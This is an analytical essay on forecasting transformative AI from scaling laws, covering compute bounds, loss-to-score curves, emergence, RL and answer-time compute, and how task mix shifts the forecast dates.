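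Doubling the number of tokens the judge needs to detect the model requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. For the judge to need 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, to reach 10-to-1 odds, the reducible loss has to fall to 2.30/1,000 = 0.0023, which is 107 times smaller than Chinchilla's. With the best split between parameters and data, that takes about 8 × 10³⁶ FLOP, or 14 trillion times the compute used for Chinchilla.

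### The effect of refitting Chinchilla

That total depends heavily on the fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and found that the published constants fit it poorly. The table applies the same formula to each paper's constants. The results are new calculations, not figures from either paper.

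| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Tokens needed for 10-to-1 odds against Chinchilla | 9 | 15 |
| Training compute for 1,000 tokens | 8 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
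| Training data for 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10¹⁹ tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ tokens |

The two fits predict similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97, but differ by a factor of about 700 in the compute needed for 1,000 tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year, that moves the date by nearly five years, even though both fits use largely the same experiments. Much of the difference comes from uncertainty about the floor E, because the method depends on the small gap between E and the loss. Neither calculation allows for running out of text, although even the smaller one requires about 100,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

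### Human judges

No real judge knows the exact probability of every token, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert learns from the text more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant "slowdown" factor. An expert with a slowdown of 50 would need 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge.

This factor greatly changes the compute estimate. With the published constants, training a model whose output an ideal judge can't tell from human text within 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10³⁶ FLOP. If the judge is an expert ten times slower than the ideal one, it takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the expert is fifty times slower, it takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only a few times more than the largest training runs of 2023.

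The researchers had no good measurement of the slowdown, so they polled their colleagues. The middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290, which by itself spreads the compute requirement over nearly ten orders of magnitude. To narrow the range, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a passage one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They also suggested checking the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to match people.

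### Why the result is an upper bound

A system can match a human expert without imitating one well. A Go program, for example, may beat every human player and still make moves that no human would. The compute needed to imitate an expert should therefore be more than enough to match one. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, therefore describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing as they have and the other assumptions not introducing too much error.

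The argument is weaker for a human judge than for an ideal one, who would eventually notice any consistent difference between the model and a person. An expert with a slowdown of 50 in effect ignores 98% of the evidence, some of which might separate a correct proof from a convincing wrong one. Lowering the requirement to suit a human judge therefore makes the number more achievable but less reliable as a bound. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett (2023) gives a personal hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, using the methods of 2022.

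### From the bound to 2029

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turned the bound into dates. It took writing a scientific paper as the transformative task, because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth greatly. A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The default 80% confidence interval for the number of tokens a human judge should need was 2,000 to 222,000.

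Epoch AI then made two adjustments. It reduced the probability of low compute requirements, because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Then, to convert the upper bound into an estimate, it moved every value in the distribution to five-sevenths of its original distance from 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP became about 3 × 10³¹. Epoch AI chose five-sevenths by judgment, and no measurement supports it over a half or nine-tenths.

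The final step was to compare these requirements with projected growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI cautioned that these figures came from an extrapolation and did not represent its authors' overall views.

At the end of 2026, the Direct Approach's median is still three years away and looks much more reasonable than Cotra's. It is also close to the 2030 that Crox got from Davidson's model, but this agreement isn't strong evidence for either date. Both calculations rely on rapid growth in effective compute, and a different guess about human judges could have moved the Direct Approach's median by a decade or more.

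The Direct Approach could handle differences between kinds of work better than biological anchors can, because a forecaster could fit a separate curve for each kind of task, decide how long the imitation has to hold up, and get a separate date for each. But Epoch AI used only one curve, fitted to general internet text, and one task. It therefore assumed that scientific writing gets easier to imitate at the same rate as everything else online. It also assumed that a system able to write a convincing paper could do the research behind it, although much of that research happens in laboratories and never appears in the text.

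### Curves that bend

Both methods also assume that a power law fitted to existing models holds for models many orders of magnitude larger. Some scaling curves do bend. To describe them, Caballero and colleagues introduced the "broken neural scaling law" in 2023. With a single bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the scale, such as training compute. The bend is at d, and f sets how gradual it is. When x is far below d, the last bracket is nearly 1 and the error above the floor a falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, this excess error falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. Progress speeds up after the bend if c₁ is positive and slows down if c₁ is negative.

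The same formula shows why earlier data can't locate a sharp bend. Suppose f is 0.2 and the largest model so far is at a tenth of d. Then (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the coming bend changes the error at that point by less than one part in a million. Ordinary variation between training runs would hide a change that small. A bend at ten times the present scale, one at a million times, and no bend at all would fit the data equally well. A gradual bend is easier to detect in advance. With f at 1 and c₁ at 0.1, the same point would be about 1% off the original line, which careful measurements might pick up.

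*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends this formula to several inputs at once, such as parameters, data and training steps. Caballero and colleagues report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas, including in one case to scales ten times larger in several dimensions. This is useful for planning the next training run, but the formula still requires estimating where each bend occurs, and the 1,000-token target is 13 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

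If the reducible loss follows the published Chinchilla law up to 10³⁰ FLOP and the exponent then halves, reaching the 1,000-token target takes about 7 × 10⁴³ FLOP, compared with 8 × 10³⁶ if the exponent stays the same. If the exponent doubles at that point, the target takes about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. With compute growing fourfold a year, the halving and doubling cases are 17 years apart, and results from the models trained so far can't show which to expect.

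## Does training loss tell us what a model can do?

Even if loss kept following its curve for another ten orders of magnitude of compute, a forecaster would still need to know what a model with a given loss can do. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring loss and test scores on the same models and fitting a second curve that predicts the scores from the loss.

### From loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The first fits a power law from training compute to loss, as in the Chinchilla formula. The second fits an S-shaped curve from loss to the score on a particular test. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a common form of the second curve:

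score = a·σ(b·(L − l₀)) + c

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. L is the loss, and c is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The best possible score is a + c. At a loss of l₀, the score is halfway between guessing and the best possible. The constant b sets how steeply the score changes with loss, and it is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

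This made-up example uses a four-option test with a best possible score of 95% and assumes that loss follows the published Chinchilla law. The steep curve has l₀ = 1.86 and b = −40, and the gentle curve has l₀ = 1.783 and b = −20.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Score, steep curve | Score, gentle curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.19 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.94 | 28% | 28% |
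| 10 | 1.86 | 58% | 37% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 86% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 93% | 63% |

The loss falls a little less with each step. On the steep curve, the score barely moves over the first hundredfold increase in compute and then doubles over the next tenfold. Someone who had tested only the first three models couldn't tell the two curves apart. But reaching a score of 80% takes about 45 times Chinchilla's compute on the steep curve and 1.4 million times on the gentle one. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would take about three years on the steep curve and ten on the gentle one.

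Fitting the S-curve adds more uncertainty because the result is sensitive to the starting values and settings that researchers choose. Prediction gets easier once models have left the flat part of the curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work in which a two-parameter law links compute directly to accuracy, provided that the models already score above chance. But predicting a date for AGI depends most on the tasks that models still fail.

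### The dispute over emergence

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tests, models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. If important abilities appear this way, we can't predict them from the scores of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Small gains on each token compound when an answer counts only if every token is right. For a ten-token answer, raising a model's chance on each token from 80% to 90% raises its chance on the whole answer from 11% to 35%. Steady progress on tokens therefore looks sudden under this scoring, and giving partial credit makes the curve smoother.

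OpenAI used a smoother measure of this kind for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes both the loss prediction and a power law fitted to the average logarithm of the pass rate on programming problems. The average improved fairly regularly, although larger models occasionally did worse on individual problems.

Scores that give partial credit don't always remove the jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point to abilities that later researchers found "stubbornly emergent". On a multiple-choice test, a model gets the point only if it finds the right option more probable than every wrong one, so its score can fall even as it gets better at predicting the right answer. For example, if training raises the probability of the right option from 30% to 40% but raises that of one wrong option from 25% to 45%, the model's score on that question drops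 from one to zero.

Schaeffer's explanation helps forecasters because a smooth measure can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is still flat. But clients mostly pay for finished work. To predict when a system will be able to do a job, a forecaster has to convert the smooth measure back into a rate of complete success, which again rises steeply.

### How often is the curve regular?

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 test tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had proposed that task performance follows a roughly straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, fitted such a line closely. On the other 28, performance worsened as loss fell, reversed direction, jumped abruptly, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

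A second project included ten of the same tasks but used different model designs and question formats. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance reversed direction in the first project and followed a clean curve in the second. The results also depended on which held-out text was used to measure loss. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to perform better at a given loss than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

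The 39% figure comes from one project's tasks and relatively small models, so it doesn't measure the share of abilities that are predictable in leading models. A small model that is guessing will show no trend, even if later progress is regular. The second project found no trend on one reading test mainly because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

In other experiments, loss appears to track performance more consistently. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained either on repeated data or on paraphrases of it. For each task, all the runs fell on a single curve of performance against loss, and performance never got worse as loss fell. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar abilities even when they differed in size and design, as long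 as the mix of training data stayed the same.

These findings are compatible, because the shape of the curve differed greatly between tasks and wasn't always predictable. Loss can largely determine a model's score even when nobody can predict the score at a loss no model has reached.

### Looking inside the average

It is hard to tell what a model can do from its loss, partly because loss is an average over every token in the text. Suppose two models predict a four-token passage that ends with the answer to a sum. Model A has a loss of 0.5 on each token, while Model B has a loss of 0.1 on each of the first three and 1.7 on the answer. Both average 0.5, but A gives the correct answer a probability of 61% and B gives it 18%.

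Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict models' test scores from their losses on individual tokens. They used data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the rest. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers used the true future losses as inputs to those curves.

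Hu and colleagues also tested a version that used only past scores, not losses. On eight of the ten benchmarks they list separately, it did better than a version that used both the scores and the average loss. For these short-range predictions, a model's past scores on a task were more informative than its average loss.

The method requires data from the start of a training run and predicts results for at most five times the compute used so far. This helps in deciding whether to continue the run. The biological anchors and the Direct Approach need predictions across many orders of magnitude of compute, for models that nobody has begun to train.

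Another approach keeps the S-curve but gives some tokens more weight than others. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that public models with similar average losses scored quite differently on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used a language model to assign a weight to each token in 550 sample texts, and adjusted the weights until the weighted loss matched known test scores. After fitting on the smaller models in each family, they predicted the scores of larger ones with an error of about three percentage points (a mean squared error of around 0.001).

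This supports the idea that the tokens contain information that the average doesn't show. But Ge and colleagues needed test scores to find the weights, and they took most of their sample texts from the same six benchmarks whose scores they were predicting. For a task that no model can yet do, there are no scores to learn the weights from.

### OpenAI's forecast

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. He argued that tests of specific abilities go out of date as models master them, whereas loss has stayed useful for years and may provide warning of abilities that nobody is testing for.

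KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the proposal, gives the main loss values and what Pachocki associates with each. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss | Model | Associated abilities | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
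| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A 2026 model | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further abilities that transform the field | About 50% |

The last row is a forecast from loss that is still open, and it could also be given a date. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article that covers both companies' figures, puts the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027, but at the 2022–2025 pace of 0.022 a year, it would take until 2028.

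The forecast lacks an outcome that could count against it. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so almost any impressive result could confirm it. He also matched the earlier losses to abilities after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who raised a similar objection to biological anchors, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, collects his reply and several others.

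The measurements also have weaknesses. They all come from one held-out set of OpenAI's own code, which the company acknowledges is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. If it doesn't, progress after GPT-4 could look slower than it was. For example, a model with a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 larger tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well.

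Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, so we can't tell what share of the reducible loss a given drop removes. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only 15% if it were 0.30.

Even so, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka finds it striking how well loss still tracks the performance people perceive. The 2026 models with much lower losses are also much more capable. But it is hard to separate the effect of lower loss from everything else that OpenAI improved at the same time.

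### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks.

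Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

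(The two companies' losses come from different code and aren't comparable.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On Epoch AI's index, the leading models gain about 16.6 points a year, so this gap equals more than a year of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a forecaster who ranked OpenAI's models by loss would have put the wrong one first.

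Loss tracks AECI scores much more closely among Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI scores for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, including three unreleased ones. Their losses fall from 0.250 to 0.225 as their scores rise from 169.9 to 186.3. A straight line through the seven points rises by about 5.6 AECI points for every 0.01 drop in loss and explains 90% of the variation in scores. But the same line predicts a score of about 155 at a loss of 0.279, and the three Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. This suggests that loss is a good guide to scores within a generation of models but a poor one between generations, though the sample is only seven models from one company, and loss and methods improved together over those months.

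The relation between loss and capability also changes over time in models from other developers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch AI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the pace of the best public models (the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%). This means about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss.

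Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material. This partly answers the worry about OpenAI's chart that newer models may look better on code simply because their developers train them on more of it. The 52% may not apply to the leading closed models, and Ivanov doesn't assume that it does.

This means the S-curve that forecasters use to convert loss to score keeps shifting. If a target ability requires a loss of 0.70 with the training methods of 2026, a loss of 0.75 might be enough with those of 2028. Adding the date to the formula, as Ivanov did, describes past shifts well. But the date is only a proxy for several years of research on RL and reasoning, and no scaling law predicts how fast that research will continue to raise scores at a given loss.

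OpenAI's record is another reason to be cautious about forecasting from loss. Its models' loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times faster, but METR found no comparable speedup in ability scores. A forecaster using loss alone would have expected too little progress in the first period and too much in the second.

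Basing safety limits on published loss could make loss an even less reliable measure of capability. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. A limit would also encourage developers to combine weaker base models with more RL. Either response would weaken the relation between loss and capability that Pachocki's forecast depends on.

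### A separate curve for reinforcement learning

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning (RL) starts, so even a better-fitted loss curve can't capture what RL adds. Researchers have begun to fit separate curves that relate RL compute to performance. They usually measure performance as the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%, so these curves have to flatten eventually.

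The best-known fit is by Khatri and colleagues, who proposed an S-shaped law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling and C is the RL compute. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1. It scores 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and just under 60% at a hundred times. Someone who saw only the first three results would see a steady gain of 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute and expect 72% next.

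Unlike the floor in the Chinchilla formula, which is a property of the text, this ceiling depends on the starting model, the training method and the problems used, so a better method can raise it. A curve fitted to one method therefore predicts when that method will stop producing gains, which might be well before progress stops.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) connects this curve to pretraining. Well below the ceiling, the middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so the study uses a simpler fit:

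R = R_ref + B·log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at some chosen amount of RL compute, C_ref, and B is now the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. Models with lower pretraining loss consistently had a higher R_ref. The relation became more regular as C_ref increased, so loss predicted the score after plenty of RL better than the score before it. For the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, loss also helped predict the ceiling.

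This is consistent with Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3, because only the study gave models with different losses the same kind of RL. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering and released GPT-4.5 without that training. A lower loss seems to give RL a better starting point, so GPT-4.5 might well have overtaken o3 after the same training. It is uncertain whether fits on such small models hold for leading ones.

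### Computation at answer time

A model's score also depends on how much computing it does while answering a question. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it showed that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time the model spent thinking. Neither kind of computing changes the pretraining loss, and OpenAI noted that the limits on scaling them differ substantially from the limits on scaling pretraining.

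One simple way to use more computing is to let the model try repeatedly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* describes a power law found in earlier studies for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

−log(chance of success in k attempts) ≈ u·k^(−v)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 10% of problems on its first attempt and that v is 0.5. It would then solve 48% with ten attempts, 79% with a hundred and 93% with a thousand. A forecaster who considered only the first attempt would call the task mostly out of reach, while one who allowed a thousand would call it nearly solved, even though the model's loss is the same in both cases.

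The extra attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the successful one. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but nobody can easily identify the best of a thousand business plans. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI can also cost at most five times as much as human labor. A hundred attempts might exceed that limit on one task and fall far below it on another. So a curve for answer-time computing can be used to predict a date only for a given kind of work and budget.

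It is also hard to tell how much RL and answer-time computing each contributed to past progress. Developers increased both within the same few months, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that ability scores began to rise faster around then. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. If that is right, RL curves fitted to mathematics or ordinary programming may be of little use for predicting performance on other work.

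### "AI scaling myths"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had anticipated much of this in their 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*. They argued that scaling laws predict only perplexity, which hardly matters to users compared with what models can do, and that no law governs when new abilities appear. Larger models had gained new abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no regularity that justified confidence in this continuing. They thought there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

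Their central point has held up well. Two years later, a company published a more detailed loss series than any other company had, and explicitly admitted that it didn't know which abilities would come next. Comparing GPT-4o and o3 shows that models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities. Researchers who successfully predict test scores do so over short ranges and rely partly on earlier scores.

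The essay was a worse guide to how far AI would progress. Readers who expected a slowdown because of it would have been wrong, since models went on to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Part of that progress came from RL and longer reasoning, which fits the claim that scaling alone wouldn't be enough. But pretraining also improved sharply in 2026, and among Anthropic's models of that year, lower loss correlated closely with higher ability. Perplexity matters more to users than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, though nobody has found a law that predicts from it which tasks a model can do.

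## What happens when the tasks in use differ from the training data?

Suppose researchers did find a regular curve of error against compute for each kind of task. People use AI for many kinds at once, so a forecaster would still have to combine the curves, and the result depends on how often each kind comes up. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of use, the average error in use is

error in use = Σ wᵢ(Eᵢ + Aᵢ·C^(−αᵢ))

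C is training compute, and each kind of task has its own floor Eᵢ, coefficient Aᵢ and exponent αᵢ. The formula is already an idealization, because scores on many tasks jump or reverse direction as compute grows instead of following a power law.

### Adding power laws

A sum of power laws with different exponents isn't a power law. More compute quickly reduces the error on tasks with large exponents, so tasks with small exponents account for a growing share of the remaining error. The average error therefore falls more and more slowly, and its rate of decline eventually approaches that of the slowest-improving tasks.

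As a made-up example, suppose one kind of task is common in the training data and another is rare. For both, the gap between the error and its floor is 1 today. The gap shrinks with exponent 0.15 on common tasks and 0.05 on rare ones. The target is an average gap of 0.25.

| Extra compute (orders of magnitude) | Average gap, 90% common and 10% rare | Rare tasks' part of the gap | Average gap, 50% of each | Rare tasks' part of the gap |
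|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 15% | 0.65 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 22% | 0.44 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.31 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 41% | 0.23 | 86% |

If 90% of the tasks people give the model are common ones, it reaches the target after about 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute. If half are common, it takes about 7.5. With compute growing by one order of magnitude a year, the same model reaches the target three years later in the second case.

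The date depends most on the tasks where performance improves slowly. If common and rare tasks are weighted equally, raising the exponent on rare tasks from 0.05 to 0.10 brings the date forward by two and a half years, compared with about eight months for raising the exponent on common tasks from 0.15 to 0.20.

The weights also change the average floor. If common tasks had a floor of 0.1 and rare ones a floor of 0.4, the average would be 0.13 with the first mix and 0.25 with the second. A total error of 0.2 would then be reachable only for users with the first mix.

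*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training data for kernel regression, a simpler type of machine learning. When the data mix several domains, the domain with the slowest-decaying structure sets the exponent. This result describes the long run, which can be far off. With the 90/10 mix above, rare tasks make up half of the gap only after 9.5 orders of magnitude, well beyond the target.

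### Why the fitted line is too optimistic

A forecaster who knows only the average error might fit one power law to it and extrapolate. Canale (2026) proves in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that this underestimates every later value when the quantity is a sum of power laws with different exponents. The paper is about the effort needed to keep larger models safe, but the algebra also applies to errors that fall with scale. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the sum is an average of the separate slopes, weighted by each term's current share of the total. As the faster-falling terms shrink, this average moves toward the slope of the slowest-falling term.

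In the example with equal weights, if the forecaster draws a straight line through today's error and the error at a hundredth of today's compute, the line reaches the target after 5.7 orders of magnitude instead of 7.5. The forecast date is then almost two years too early. The mistake is hard to detect from the data because, halfway between the two points, the true average is less than 1% below the line.

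Canale notes that the result can fail if some of the terms don't follow power laws. For example, if a method suddenly improved performance on the slow tasks, the straight line could be too pessimistic.

### Skills and their frequencies

Why would different tasks have different exponents? One family of theories traces them to how often each skill appears in the data.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzes a learner that can only memorize. Each example belongs to one of infinitely many types, and the learner gets a type right once it has seen it. If type i has frequency θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

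error = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Here (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that the learner has not seen type i after n examples, and θᵢ is the chance that this type comes up next. After 1,000 examples, the learner has almost certainly seen a type that makes up 1% of the data, but there is a 99% chance that it has missed one that makes up 0.001%.

The shape of the learning curve depends on these frequencies. If m types are equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). But many real frequencies, including those of words, follow Zipf's law, in which a few types are very common and many are rare. If θᵢ is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as the power law n^(−α/(1+α)). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) finds the same contrast between uniform and Zipf frequencies.

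Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or facts, called quanta, which a model has either learned or not. Training teaches the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th skill has frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest of the list:

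remaining error ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)), summed over k > n, ≈ n^(−α)/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, so the error falls as N^(−α). If the model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues showed that average error can fall smoothly even when networks learn each subtask rather suddenly. They trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law.

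### When use has other frequencies

Michaud and colleagues assume that skills are as common in testing as in training. The same sum also works when the frequencies differ, which gives a simple theory of distribution shift. The model learns skills in an order set by their frequency in training, while how much each skill improves performance depends on how often it is needed in use.

If the k-th skill in the training order has a frequency in use proportional to k^(−(γ+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining error in use proportional to n^(−γ). This error therefore falls with model size as N^(−γ) instead of N^(−α). With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, a model ten times larger has 60% less error on text like its training data, but only 21% less in use. For the same series of models, the exponent is smaller for users who rely more on rare skills.

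A company might also rely heavily on one skill that is late in the training order. Suppose 20% of its work depends on the 10,000th skill. With α = 0.4, less than a millionth of the training examples involve that skill, so learning it barely changes the training loss. The model's error rate on the company's work would stay high through years of steady progress, then drop by up to 20 percentage points when the model learned the skill.

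A skill that never appears in training has a frequency of zero, so in these theories no model ever learns it. If 5% of use depends on such skills, the error on that 5% is permanent. Real models sometimes succeed at tasks that weren't in their training data, which the theories don't account for. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the skill theory, points out that repeated passes over a dataset create no new rare skills, so more computation on the same text doesn't help with these either.

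### How well does the skill theory hold up?

Michaud and colleagues found suggestive evidence in Pythia, a family of open language models. Loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.083. They then grouped the models' predictions into apparent skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly matched this exponent. But they had left out the largest model because it didn't fit the curve. Also, loss on most tokens fell at several scales, which suggests that most predictions depend on many skills.

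*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Difficulty, as well as frequency, can affect the order in which models learn. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that, on artificial tasks, models improved on easy levels before hard ones, even when all levels were equally common.

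A task's structure also affects how much data a model needs to learn it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data built from nested layers of rules. The learning curve for such data is S-shaped, and the number of examples needed to reach its steep part grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model could therefore learn simple tasks long before it learns equally common tasks that combine many layers of rules.

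*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the scaling exponent directly to two properties of language. If this works for specialized kinds of text, a forecaster could estimate an exponent for each kind without training a series of models. The paper also cites experiments that produced power laws from data with no obvious power law in it, so uneven frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

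### Could all the exponents be the same?

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponents hardly depend on the data and instead come from general features of language models, such as the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. In this account, the reducible loss falls as the 1/3 power of the amount of data and, with the best allocation, as the 1/6 power of compute. Different data would change only the coefficients, which correspond to Aᵢ in the formula for error in use.

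If every kind of task had the same exponent, the sum would be a true power law and extrapolating with a straight line would be correct, but the weights would still affect the date. Suppose the gap on rare tasks is always three times the gap on common ones, and the average gap with a 90/10 mix is 1 today. Reducing it to 0.25 then takes 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute with that mix, and 4.9 with equal weights. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, changing the mix moves the date by 1.3 years instead of three.

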